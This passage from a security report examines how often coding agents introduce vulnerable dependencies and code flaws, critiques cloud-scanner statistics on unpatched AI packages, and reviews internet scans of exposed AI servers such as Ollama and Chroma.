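The instruction made almost no difference, and four models did slightly worse with it. To follow it, a model would have to remember which of thousands of package versions have flaws. Giving the models a list of versions to use worked much better. Some risk remained because a few packages had no version free of known CVEs and the models added packages that were not on the list.

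A test by Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking dependencies, had similar results. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 49% of the dependency versions that coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities and another 34% did not exist. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives the vulnerable share as 44% to 49%, depending on the model. Agents with access to suitable tools made safe choices three times as often as those without.

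Agents working on established projects choose vulnerable versions far less often. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Of the 37,574 package versions that agents added or switched to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public. The share for human programmers was 1.64%, though the two groups may have worked on different tasks. A patched version was available at the time for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

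The gap between 2.46% and roughly 50% exists largely because the studies count different things. Singla and colleagues counted single versions instead of whole answers, included packages that have never had a CVE, and ignored vulnerabilities published later. An agent in an established project can also reuse the packages already there. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests from the same collection introduced a new dependency. A new application has no existing packages to reuse, so its rate of vulnerable choices probably lies between 2.46% and roughly 50%.

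### Flaws in the code itself

The security company Tenzai gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin) the same instructions for building three applications, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications, but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. All five agents introduced a server-side request forgery flaw, and four wrote code that let customers order a negative number of items. Tenzai was most concerned about protections that the agents had left out. None of the applications guarded against cross-site request forgery, according to OX Security, which dates the test to December 2025.

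Veracode, which sells code scanners, runs a narrower test more often. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a single function from a comment, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode checks the code with its static analysis tool, which reads code without running it.

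Veracode's latest round of tests, in summer 2026, covered 11 new models. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code in 68% of tasks, while six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in any of the tests described here, and both already have successors. The average across more than 100 models over four years is 56%, and Veracode reports that it has not changed, although nearly all the code now compiles.

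Every task in the test offers an opportunity for one of four flaws, whereas much ordinary code offers none, so the result does not show that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. The rate depends on the tasks chosen. For example, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in over 80% of the code in an Endor Labs benchmark of coding agents.

The results also vary widely between types of flaw:

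| Flaw | What secure code requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A standard type of query that keeps values separate from commands | None exploitable in Tenzai's test |
| Weak cryptography | The name of a modern algorithm | Over 85% of tasks passed in an earlier Veracode round |
| Cross-site scripting | Making users' text harmless before a browser displays it | None exploitable in Tenzai's test; 15% of tasks passed in Veracode's |
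| Log injection | Cleaning users' text before writing it to a log | About 12% of tasks passed in an earlier Veracode round |
| Server-side request forgery | A decision about which addresses the application may fetch | All five agents failed Tenzai's test |
| Faulty business rules | Knowledge of what the business allows | Four of five agents accepted negative orders |

Models do well where one standard solution works in almost every program. A model can write a safe database query or pick a modern algorithm without knowing the rest of the application. Server-side request forgery has no such general solution. An application that shows link previews has to fetch addresses that its users supply, and someone must decide which ones to block. The right permissions also vary, since whether a manager may see a colleague's salary depends on the company. SecurityWeek reports that the agents managed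 basic permissions but made mistakes with complicated ones.

A line of code that writes text to a log or a web page is safe if the program produced the text, but can allow log injection or cross-site scripting if an outsider did. Veracode attributes the low scores to models' difficulty in recognising untrusted data as it moves through a program. A model that sees only one function may be unable to tell where the function's data came from.

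The two tests seem to contradict each other on cross-site scripting. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15%, but Tenzai found no exploitable case. According to a talk description from AppSec Day Israel, the agents' code often failed to clean users' input, but the agents built their pages with frameworks that make text harmless by default. A static scanner that checks one function could therefore report a flaw that an attacker could not exploit in the finished application. The agents' good result depends on the framework, and failing to clean input could be dangerous in an application without that protection.

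### Patches for existing software

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied patches instead of new applications. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from GitHub with the developers' own solutions. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 about 21,000 reports and the files the developers had changed. Three static scanners checked the results. They counted a finding only if at least two scanners flagged the same file and a researcher then judged the threat plausible.

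Llama's patches introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches for the same reports. A newer model, GPT-5.4 nano, did much better on a smaller set of 2,294 reports, introducing 3 vulnerabilities against the developers' 2. The researchers also checked published patches from four coding agents, at least three of which ran Claude models from 2024 or early 2025. Patches from all four introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands had the most, with 44, but 35 of those came from three reports.

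Even Llama added only about one vulnerability for every 155 reports, since most repairs do not touch security-sensitive code. The comparison also favours the developers, because their patches had been reviewed and merged, while nobody had reviewed the models' patches. The four agents solved only 22% to 34% of the problems, so a maintainer would have rejected many of their patches. The scanners probably missed some flaws on both sides, because the two-scanner rule discards any flaw that only one scanner can detect.

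Sajadi and colleagues found that vulnerable patches tended to change more files. Most of the vulnerabilities in Llama's patches came from reports that lacked useful details, such as a code example or the expected behaviour. People who describe an application to a coding agent in two sentences leave out the same kind of detail.

### Code in real projects

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests by coding agents, concentrating on files where a mistake could do serious damage. They used a language model to sort the changes and analysed some by hand. They found that 38.9% of the pull requests had at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests a weakness but does not prove that anyone could exploit it. Most of the smells (82.3%) concerned supply-chain integrity, meaning whether a project can trust the outside components it uses. Almost all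 the critical ones were passwords or access keys written directly into the code.

Sakib and colleagues attribute 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets to the human collaborators on these pull requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a September study of five coding agents, found hard-coded credentials in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (0.9%) than people's (2.2%). Code that runs text as a program without proper checks was also rarer in the agents' work (0.2%) than in people's (0.8%). No type of flaw was reliably more common in the agents' code.

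Most changes by AI agents do not affect security. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.53% of agents' pull requests that received no comments left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged.

These studies mostly describe agents working in projects with experienced maintainers. There is much less evidence about applications that people build alone with app-building services. The security-testing company Escape scanned 5,600 live applications made with such tools. According to OX Security's summary, Escape found over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data.

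That is about one vulnerability for every three applications, whereas Tenzai found more than four in each. A scan of thousands of live sites cannot examine each one as closely, and it will usually miss faulty permissions that appear only after login. Escape's figures do show that some owners put applications online without noticing that their access keys were public. Determining whether AI made these applications less secure would require an identical scan of applications written by people.

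### Whether reminders and reviews help

*LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) states that the models in Veracode's tests received no security-specific guidance, so the 56% figure may understate what a careful user can get.

There is some evidence that security guidance works. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, tested agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 93 software setup tasks. In 21% of the runs, the agent did something insecure, most often exposing information. The researchers then tried security reminders and feedback on the agents' actions. The effect varied between models, but GPT-4.1 avoided or corrected the problem in 96.8% of cases. These models are now old, and the tasks involved setting up software rather than writing it.

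A reminder can help when a model has learned the safe method but didn't use it. It helped little with package versions in Wang and colleagues' test, where the models needed facts they could not reliably recall. A reminder also would not give an agent the rules on who may see which salaries. The user has to supply those rules, and a user without programming experience may not realise they are needed.

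Review by people or software can catch some of the remaining flaws. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no increased risk of bugs in agents' changes that projects had accepted, and suggests that reviewers' growing familiarity with such code may be one reason. That result covers bugs in general, but on security, Sakib and colleagues found that automated and human review together missed 81.1% of the leaked credentials before projects accepted the code. Leaked credentials are among the easier flaws to search for, so these projects probably lacked a suitable check or their developers ignored its warnings.

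AI review before launch is promising, but little direct evidence supports it. Tenzai's own automated product found the 69 flaws quickly, so other automated tools could presumably find many of them too. It is less certain that AI could repair them, because many of the coding agents' patches for flaws in AI software failed inspection.

### Maintenance after launch

Maintainers of popular open-source projects look after the code whether a person or an agent wrote it, and they treat agents' security work with caution. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted agents' security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests, and took longer to review them.

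Agents have also done little to keep dependencies safe. In Singla and colleagues' data, 826 of the agents' changes removed a known vulnerability and 924 introduced one, compared with 1,975 and 659 for people. This partly reflects the work each group did. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes, and agents' averaged fewer than two. Many of the human ones were therefore probably bulk upgrades, which remove old flaws that an agent would mostly leave in place unless asked to upgrade.

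None of these studies tracks who updates AI-written applications outside such projects. Indirect evidence suggests that many depend on one person. Plate and Compagna found that individuals had built 75% of the MCP servers in 10,663 repositories, though people wrote some of those servers by hand. SecurityWeek expects staff with no training in programming to build more of their companies' applications. A marketing employee could have an agent build a sign-up page for one conference, then forget about it and leave it online with the attendees' addresses still on it.

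An app-building service could take over some maintenance by upgrading packages for all its customers, but a flaw in the service can also affect many of them. SecurityWeek has reported that a flaw in one such platform, Base44, exposed companies' private applications. The service can fix such a flaw centrally, while customers remain responsible for the permissions in their own applications, as they are on SageMaker.

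Even an owner who responds to every alert may face difficult upgrades. Singla and colleagues found that 36.8% of the vulnerable package choices made by agents needed a new major version to reach a patched release, compared with 12.9% of those made by people. Wang and colleagues applied a stricter standard, looking for versions with no known CVEs, and found none in the same major series for 95% of the vulnerable versions in their test. An owner who did not write the application's code will probably have to ask an agent to adapt it to the new major version.

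## Cloud scanner surveys of unpatched AI software

Cloud scanners examine the systems that companies are running, so they give better evidence of whether operators installed a fix than studies of code repositories, which rarely show it. A customer gives the scanner access to its cloud account, and the scanner raises an alert for every known flaw in the packages on the customer's virtual machines and in its container images. Some scanner companies pool their customers' results and publish them.

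Orca Security surveyed more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026 and compared many of the results with those in its 2024 report.

| Measure | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a vulnerable AI package | 62% | 81.2% |
| Organisations with a critical flaw in an AI package | Not given | 74.1% |
| Average CVSS score | 6.9 | 8.79 |
| Share with a public exploit | 0.2% | 50.1% |
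| Fixable alerts still open | Not given | 99.9% |

Orca's data indicate that most of these customers have an outdated package somewhere in the software their AI applications use. This is not enough to support Orca's conclusion that AI packages have become far more dangerous in two years and that hardly anyone patches them.

### The 99.9% figure

Orca counted 104,390 alerts for which a fix was available, and 104,284 of them were open. Orca concludes that defenders are "patching roughly one in a thousand of the fixes available to them". That follows only if the 104,390 include alerts that customers had already fixed. If the data excludes fixed alerts, nearly all the alerts in it will be open no matter how many fixes customers apply.

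Suppose a scanner raises 1,000 alerts at a company, which then fixes 700 of them. Of all the alerts raised, 30% are still open. A snapshot taken afterwards contains only the 300 unfixed alerts, so it shows 100% open, the same as for a company that fixed nothing.

Orca's product keeps track of closed alerts. According to Orca Security's description of its link with Jira, a program for assigning work, closing a Jira ticket also closes the alert, and Orca then checks the system and reopens the alert if the problem is still there. Devo's *The tags beginning with cnapp.orca*, a guide to importing Orca's alert records into another security product, lists fields for when and why an alert was closed. Orca could therefore have calculated a true repair rate, but the survey does not make clear whether it did. It describes the 104,390 as alerts "that could be closed today", which suggests a snapshot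 of alerts that were still open. The other 106 may be alerts that customers had dismissed or that Orca was still checking.

The total is unlikely to include fixed alerts. If it did, more than 1,200 companies would have fixed only 106 alerts between them, fewer than one for every eleven companies. Routine rebuilds alone should upgrade more packages than that. Snyk's customers had resolved about 10% of their findings, a share a hundred times larger.

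Tenable's *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations?*, from another company that sells scanners, cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. The median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Companies prioritise KEV flaws, so a lower rate for AI packages would be unsurprising, but the drop from 26% to 0.1% is so large that the 99.9% figure is almost certainly a product of the counting method.

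A snapshot also exaggerates neglect because unfixed alerts accumulate while fixed ones drop out. Suppose a company receives 100 new alerts every month, fixes 90 of them within a week and never fixes the other ten. After a year it has 120 neglected alerts and about 20 recent ones that it will soon fix. Neglected alerts make up about 85% of the snapshot, although the company fixes 90% of its alerts within a week. To measure patching properly, Orca could take all the alerts raised in one month and report how many were still open after 30, 60 and 90 days.

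The 99.9% is a share of alerts, though the conclusion of Orca's survey and Help Net Security's headline both describe it as a share of "vulnerabilities." One vulnerability can raise an alert in every container image that includes the affected package, so the 104,390 alerts come from far fewer vulnerabilities.

### Organisations with at least one flaw

An organisation counts towards the 81.2% if it has one vulnerable AI package anywhere in its systems. (Orca specifies a "High vulnerability" in its summary but any known vulnerability in the detailed chapter.) An organisation with more packages is more likely to have at least one with a flaw, even if it maintains each package as well as an organisation with fewer does. If each package independently has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, an organisation with *n* packages has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of having at least one vulnerable package.

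| Number of packages | Chance of at least one vulnerable package |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 19 | 62% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 33 | 82% |

Going from 19 packages to 33 would therefore be enough to match Orca's increase from 62% to 81.2%, with no change in a company's patching. The table does not estimate how many packages Orca's customers have, because it treats packages as independent, and a team that neglects one tends to neglect others. But the number has probably grown. Orca found agent frameworks at 56% of AI adopters and vector databases, which store documents in a form that models can search, at 64%, neither of which it tracked in 2024.

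The two percentages may also refer to different groups. The 2026 figure is a share of organisations with AI packages, while the 2024 report says only that "62% of organizations" had deployed a vulnerable one. The machine-learning library scikit-learn went from 43% of organisations in the 2024 report to 82.5% of AI adopters in 2026. An already well-established library is unlikely to have spread that fast, so the 2024 percentages were probably shares of all Orca's customers, including those with no AI packages. If so, the comparable 2024 figure was higher than 62%.

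Security Magazine's *84% of Organizations Are Now Using AI in the Cloud* (2025) reports on another Orca survey, in which 84% of organisations used AI in the cloud and 62% had a vulnerable AI package. If both figures are shares of all organisations, about 74% of the AI users had a vulnerable package, and the increase to 81.2% would be about 7 percentage points instead of 19.

Figures for single packages avoid some of these problems. Orca gives the share of AI adopters that have each package and, in another table, the share that have a version with at least one CVE. Dividing the second share by the first gives the share of each package's users that have a vulnerable version.

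| Package | AI adopters that have it | AI adopters with a vulnerable version | Share of users with a vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 82.5% | 58.5% | 71% |
| PyTorch | 63.8% | 42.5% | 67% |
| transformers | 60.8% | 42.7% | 70% |
| ONNX | 55.3% | 31.8% | 58% |
| TensorFlow | 48.5% | 36.0% | 74% |

In the 2024 report, the equivalent shares for ten packages ranged from 23% to 87%, so there is no clear sign that patching has got worse. The shares are still high, with about two thirds of the organisations that use PyTorch having a vulnerable version on at least one system. On a training machine, that version could let a malicious model file run an attacker's code. The survey does not show whether the affected system is a busy model server or an unused notebook.

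### What counts as an AI package

Orca's vulnerability rankings include two general-purpose libraries, Pillow and NumPy. Pillow opens, resizes and saves images, and online shops use it for product photos. NumPy does calculations on large tables of numbers, and engineers, banks and AI developers use it. Orca's list of the ten most common flaws also includes flaws in streamlit, which builds web dashboards, and geopandas, which handles map data.

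Including libraries like Pillow is reasonable if the question is whether an AI application is exposed. A chatbot that accepts photos may well use Pillow, and a flaw in Pillow is then a flaw in the chatbot's AI stack. But a reader who learns that 81.2% of companies have vulnerable "AI packages" will probably picture model servers and agent frameworks. Some of these companies might have had the same old copy of Pillow even if they had not used AI.

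Orca also applies its definition of an AI package inconsistently, including Pillow when it ranks vulnerabilities but not when it ranks adoption. The 2026 survey lists scikit-learn as the most deployed AI package, at 82.5% of AI adopters, and omits both Pillow and NumPy from that ranking. Pillow is first in the survey's vulnerability ranking, at 92.1%.

The 92.1% figure is doubtful because it exceeds the 81.2% of AI adopters that have any vulnerable AI package. It may be the share of AI adopters that have any version of Pillow. Orca's recommendations use it for a single Pillow flaw, CVE-2026-25990, but another table in the same survey lists that flaw at 72.8%.

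The 2024 report lists neither library among the most used packages or among those with CVEs. Scikit-learn needs NumPy to run, so every organisation with scikit-learn also has NumPy, which would have ranked at or near the top of the list if Orca had counted it. The 2024 report mentions NumPy only as a dependency that makes AI packages harder to upgrade. Orca therefore seems to have widened its definition of an AI package between the two surveys, which by itself would increase the share of organisations with a vulnerable one.

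Newer AI tools contribute few of the alerts. Orca lists 1,131 alerts for the three most affected MCP development kits and 678 for LangChain's connection to OpenAI's models. The alerts in its three tables of emerging AI tools total 2,347, equivalent to about 2% of the 104,390 fixable alerts. The number is low partly because companies installed these tools recently. MCP servers also often have flaws without CVE numbers, which this type of scanner cannot detect.

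The survey's figures on server software are more useful for judging danger because servers accept requests over a network. Orca's ranking of the most severe packages lists MLflow at 30.2% of AI adopters, Ray (which spreads AI work across many machines) at 37.8%, and vLLM at 8.7%. All three have an average severity score above 9.

### The jump in public exploits

Orca's 2026 survey reports that the share of alerts with a public exploit rose 250-fold, from 0.2% in its 2024 report to 50.1%. In its summary of the survey, Orca Security (2026) describes this as "a working exploit that any attacker can find and use". However, the 2024 report describes the 0.2% as a share of vulnerabilities, not alerts. If the earlier survey counted each flaw once, the two percentages measure different things.

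The share of alerts that involve a flaw with a public exploit can be much higher than the share of flaws that have one. Suppose only one of 100 flaws has a public exploit, and that flaw is on 100 machines while each of the others is on one. If a scanner raises one alert for each flaw on each machine, only 1% of the flaws have a public exploit, but 100 of the 199 alerts (50.3%) are for the flaw that does.

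CVE-2026-25990, the most common flaw in Orca's survey, is an error in how Pillow reads PSD files, Photoshop's image format. A specially made file causes Pillow to write data outside the memory reserved for it, which can crash the program and may let an attacker run code. The flaw became public on 11 February 2026, and Pillow 12.1.1 fixes it.

Public records conflict on whether an exploit exists. The vulnerability tracker page *CVE-2026-25990* (2026) shows that the first severity rating included a marker for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that an attack is possible. An update on 30 April, during the quarter that Orca studied, removed the marker. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, CISA had already assessed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication.

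The tracker also lists 14 GitHub projects as public exploits or demonstrations. They include a wallpaper changer, a video editor and a tool for cutting clips from YouTube, and several are older than the CVE entry. The tracker's software probably listed them because it found the CVE number in a note about upgrading Pillow. Orca does not name the source of its exploit data, but a scanner that relied on such a list, or on the original marker, would label every alert for this flaw as having a public exploit.

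It is unclear whether this flaw alone could produce the 50.1%. If Orca raised one alert per organisation, the flaw would account for about 900 alerts at most, less than 1% of the fixable total. It would account for half of the total only if each affected organisation had about 60 alerts for it. That is possible if Orca raises a separate alert for every container image, because a company may build dozens of images on the same parent image.

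NumPy may have contributed too. The NVD has labelled a bug report on NumPy's most common flaw, CVE-2021-34141, an "Exploit" since December 2021. If Orca added NumPy to its definition after 2024 and uses these labels, the share with an exploit would have risen without anyone writing a new exploit. Attackers have working exploits for some AI software, including Langflow, but the 250-fold increase is not a reliable measure of how much the danger has grown.

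The average severity has similar problems. Orca's score of 8.9 for the Pillow flaw uses version 4 of CVSS, while the 2024 average of 6.9 used version 3. The 8.9 is also out of date, since OSV's *CVE-2026-25990* (2026) gives a revised score of 8.6 that treats the attack as local instead of remote. NVD analysts, using version 3.1, expected the flaw to crash a program but not to expose or alter data.

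An alert can be labelled fixable before the operator has a fix to install, because operators who get Pillow inside a commercial product have to wait for the vendor to rebuild that product. GCVE lists the first fixed builds of several Red Hat products, and the build numbers appear to be timestamps. If so, Red Hat built some fixed images for its AI Inference Server 16 days after the flaw became public, but the first ones for version 2.25 of its OpenShift AI platform took 63 days and the last listed took 153. Some customers would therefore have had an alert labelled fixable, but no fixed image from Red Hat to install, for the whole second quarter.

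### The harmless flaw in NumPy

CVE-2021-34141 is the second most common flaw in Orca's survey and affects 46.9% of AI adopters. Orca compares it to Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that let outsiders take over servers, because both are in vulnerable libraries that remain in use despite efforts to patch them. Both flaws became public in December 2021, but they have little else in common.

NumPy uses short text labels to describe the type of data in a table, such as whole numbers. The code that compared these labels was incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-34141*, an attacker could cause "slightly incorrect copying" by constructing a particular label. NumPy's developers call the behaviour "completely harmless".

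The entry's history shows how a trivial flaw can look serious. NVD's first analysis, on 22 December 2021, assumed that a remote attacker could read data, alter it and shut the program down, which gives a severity score of 9.8. On 4 January 2022 the analysts reduced this to a slight effect on availability, which gives 5.3. The word "disputed" appeared in the description the same day and was removed the next, although the developers' statement remained. Anyone who sees only the score and the CVE number will not learn that the developers disagree.

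Red Hat's *CVE-2021-34141* finds "essentially no risk of exploitation" in the company's products. An attacker would need to supply an unchecked label, which requires a privileged account or an unusual configuration. They would also need to be able to run code of their choice already, so the copying error would gain them little.

Databases also differ on which versions have the flaw. NVD's list ends at version 1.22.0, but Debian's *CVE-2021-34141* marks version 2.2.4 as vulnerable. A scanner that uses Debian's list could raise an alert on a machine with a much newer version, so the 46.9% depends partly on which database Orca consults.

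If Orca follows the NVD, nearly half of its AI-using customers have a copy of NumPy from 2021 or earlier. These old copies deserve attention even though the flaw does not, because a system that nobody has upgraded for more than four years probably has other old packages, and some of those may have flaws an attacker can use.

### AI workloads compared with others

Orca's survey gives no matching 2026 figures for software without AI, so it cannot show whether AI systems are worse maintained than other systems. Tenable (2025) reports a critical vulnerability in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software installed and in 50% of those without. A workload is a single computing job or service, such as a virtual machine or container, so these figures describe individual systems more directly than Orca's, which are percentages of companies.

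The difference doesn't necessarily come from AI code. Tenable's main example is a critical flaw in curl, a general tool for transferring data over a network. Curl comes with many Linux systems, whether or not they run AI. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* reports the flaw in 30% of AI workloads, and *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* notes that it was still unfixed more than a year after the flaw was published.

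AI workloads also tend to contain a lot of software. If every package has the same chance of a critical flaw, a workload needs about 1.7 times as many packages to go from a 50% to a 70% chance of having at least one. Machine-learning images average about 10 gigabytes in open-source projects, and could plausibly contain that many more packages than ordinary images. Tenable's figures therefore show that AI workloads are more likely to contain a critical flaw, but not that their operators are more careless. Comparing how long the same curl flaw went unpatched in both groups would be a better measure of care.

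Tenable's newer telemetry covers more companies but is harder to interpret, because Tenable does not say whether it counted an issue again each time a scan found it. In one 30-day period, Tenable detected 457 million AI-related security issues across more than 7,000 organisations, an average of 62,000 each. If it scanned every system daily and counted every result, the average organisation would have had about 2,000 separate issues. Most of the issues detected were configuration errors, exposed credentials and unmanaged dependencies rather than standard CVEs.

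The same telemetry shows that old flaws also persist outside AI software. Tenable found 3,569 organisations still exposed to Log4Shell and 1,430 exposed to the 2017 flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware. Both flaws are far more dangerous than NumPy's copying error, and their fixes have been available for years. Slow patching is a general problem that affects AI applications because they include ordinary software.

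### Which flaws need patching

A company with thousands of open alerts has to decide which to address first, and many security specialists argue that only a small fraction matter. Black Kite's *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (2026) makes an extreme version of this argument. It reports that attackers exploited over 800 of the more than 48,000 CVEs published in 2025, or about 1.7%. Black Kite's researchers examined 1,240 high-priority flaws and found only 58 that posed "a genuine, discoverable, and exploitable threat" to companies through their suppliers.

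Black Kite sells assessments of suppliers, and its criteria suit that work. A flaw qualifies only if an outsider can discover which companies have the affected product. A bank can use the list to decide which suppliers to question. The Pillow flaw would not qualify even if attackers were exploiting it, because nobody outside a supplier can see which version of Pillow its chatbot uses. An operator therefore cannot use the count of 58 to work out how many flaws to fix in its own systems.

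A stronger argument for ignoring most alerts is that many applications never run the vulnerable code. Suppose a chatbot accepts only text but has the image library Pillow installed because another package requires it. The scanner reports a flaw in Pillow, but the chatbot never opens an image, so an attacker has no obvious way to exploit it. Reachability analysis checks for this by tracing which functions an application can call, starting from the points where outsiders can send it data. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the operator can give the alert a low priority.

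Reachability analysis works less well for some AI software. A Python program can choose a function by name while it runs, and a tool that only reads the code may miss the connection. It would miss the one in ms-swift. With agents, a prompt injection can change which tools the model calls. The result can also become outdated. If the chatbot's developers later let customers upload photos, the Pillow flaw becomes reachable even though the package has not changed.

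Those who favour faster and broader patching reply that attackers now exploit new flaws too quickly for operators to sort them carefully first. Black Kite cites the security company Mandiant, which found that exploitation began on average seven days before public disclosure. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is consistent with the view that they never use most flaws. It also gives limited support to faster patching, since an operator cannot install a fix that does not yet exist. Limiting an application's permissions and network access helps whether or not a fix is available.

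The disagreement depends largely on why most flaws go unexploited. Some, such as NumPy's copying error, are useless to attackers and will remain so even if exploits become easier to write. Others may have gone unused because writing an exploit took more work than it was worth, and AI tools are reducing that work. If many flaws are of the second kind, the exploitation rate will rise above the past 1% to 2%, and operators who wait for evidence of attacks will more often wait too long.

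Deciding not to patch also takes time. Moving from Pillow 12.1.0 to 12.1.1 is a small upgrade, and for most teams it would be easier than proving that no customer can submit a PSD file. Analysis is more worthwhile when an upgrade is difficult, such as a new PyTorch release that needs a new GPU driver on a shared cluster. The same flaw can require a small upgrade for one team and a large one for another. A team still on Pillow 10.3 has to cross two major versions to reach the fix, and may reasonably block PSD files first.

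| Flaw | How common scanners found it | What an attacker needs | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, CVE-2026-25990 | 72.8% of AI adopters (Orca Security) | An application that opens the attacker's PSD file | Upgrade quickly if outsiders can submit images, otherwise at the next rebuild |
| NumPy, CVE-2021-34141 | 46.9% of AI adopters (Orca Security) | Unusual access, including the ability to run code | Find out why the system is so old, and upgrade it as a whole |
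| curl, CVE-2023-38545 | 30% of AI workloads (Tenable) | A program that uses curl through a SOCKS5 proxy, a type of relay server | Rebuild on an updated parent image, urgently if the program uses such a proxy |

Orca's advice relies heavily on how common a flaw is. The company tells readers to start with Pillow and then work through the packages with the highest severity scores. Its next instruction is "Patch scikit-learn now", for a flaw that scores only 5.3 but affects about a third of AI adopters. Attackers do prefer widespread software, so prevalence has some value as a warning, but it does not show whether an outsider can reach a particular operator's copy. A company with an old scikit-learn on an isolated machine and an old MLflow server on its main network should upgrade MLflow first.

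Patching also addresses only part of the risk. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common starting point for breaches in Verizon's data, as reported by Tenable, but they accounted for 31% of the total. The rest began in other ways, such as with stolen credentials. An operator could patch every flagged package in an AI application and still lose its data through an access key left in a public repository. Orca found AI keys in insecure locations at 29.5% of AI adopters.

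## Internet scans of exposed AI servers

Every company in the cloud scanner surveys had given a security firm access to its account. An internet scan needs no permission, so it also covers hobbyists, universities and companies that have never bought a scanner. But it finds only the servers that respond to requests from the public internet, and researchers usually have to infer from those responses whether a server is vulnerable.

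### How a scan identifies a server

A server on the public internet has a numerical address, and each program that accepts connections waits on a numbered port at that address. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try all of them. Services such as Shodan and Censys do this continuously and let customers search the results.

A scanner connects to the ports that AI products normally use and records the replies. Ollama is easy to recognise because it answers a web request with the words "Ollama is running". Other products have a characteristic page title or error message. Many products, including Ollama and Chroma, a database that chatbots use to search a company's documents, also report their version number to anyone who requests it.

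The scanning service can then look up the version in a vulnerability database. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-45830*, for example, has a separate identifier for each affected release of Chroma, starting with 0.4.17. A server that reports one of those releases counts as vulnerable, although nobody has tried the attack on it. Researchers rarely try it, because testing a flaw that lets an attacker run code would mean breaking into a stranger's computer.

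Scans can count servers that answer a connection (reachable), servers that carry out requests without a login (unauthenticated), or servers that run a version with a known flaw (vulnerable). These counts can differ greatly, and none alone shows what a stranger could do.

| Login required? | Known flaw | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Use the server, and often read or change its data |
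| Yes | One that only logged-in users can exploit | Little, without a stolen password |
| No | One that only logged-in users can exploit | Exploit it, if the server gives every visitor a user's permissions |
| Yes | One that works before the login check | Exploit it |

### TrendAI's scans in late 2025

Girnus and colleagues used Shodan to examine more than 313,000 servers from the beginning of September to mid-December 2025. They also counted MCP servers in the second half of that year.

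| Product | Purpose | Servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | Nearly 230,000, of which over 113,000 confirmed |
| ComfyUI | Provides an interface for image generators | Over 35,000 |
| Chroma | Stores documents for chatbots | 2,500 |
| MCP servers | Offer tools to models | 1,467 |

The larger Ollama figure includes every server that hosted the program at some point in the period. If Shodan's data identify servers by address, a home computer whose address changes every week could be counted several times. The smaller figure of 113,000 is more reliable because it counts only servers that gave the expected answers to basic status queries. The ComfyUI count is probably inflated because one cloud provider seems to install the program automatically on every model server it sets up.

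By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. It has no built-in login, so operators who open it to a network have to put another web server in front of it to check passwords. Many don't, and upgrading Ollama would not keep strangers out of their servers. Intruders can run models at the owner's expense, and on many of these servers they can also replace a model with a malicious one or rewrite its system prompt.

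Most of the servers were also out of date. TrendAI's researchers describe older Ollama versions as "overwhelmingly dominant", and the current version, 0.13, was not among the 15 most common. They also compared the age of the servers with the age of the software. If operators upgraded regularly, many servers would be much older than the version they run, but the two ages were close. The researchers conclude that most operators install Ollama once and never update it. The comparison could miss operators who upgrade by renting a new cloud machine, because their servers look new. But those upgrades would also take old versions off the internet, and old versions were the most common.

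They suggest that developers install Ollama to get a particular model and see no reason to upgrade it afterwards. Upgrading should be fairly easy, because the way other programs communicate with Ollama has hardly changed. Chroma's users had more reason not to upgrade, because its developers changed that interface in 2025 and an upgrade could break an application. The most common version on exposed servers was 0.6.3, from January 2025. The newest release, 1.3.6, did not appear, but it had come out only on 12 December.

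Download statistics are much more favourable. pepy.tech's *chromadb*, a page of statistics on Chroma's Python package, shows that the newest version accounted for 57.4% of downloads over one quarter of 2026 and version 0.6.3 for only 3.0%. Some of the difference may reflect upgrades since TrendAI's scan. But downloads are weak evidence about the servers most likely to be unpatched, because automated builds may download a package many times a day, while a server that someone installed in January 2025 and forgot downloaded it once.

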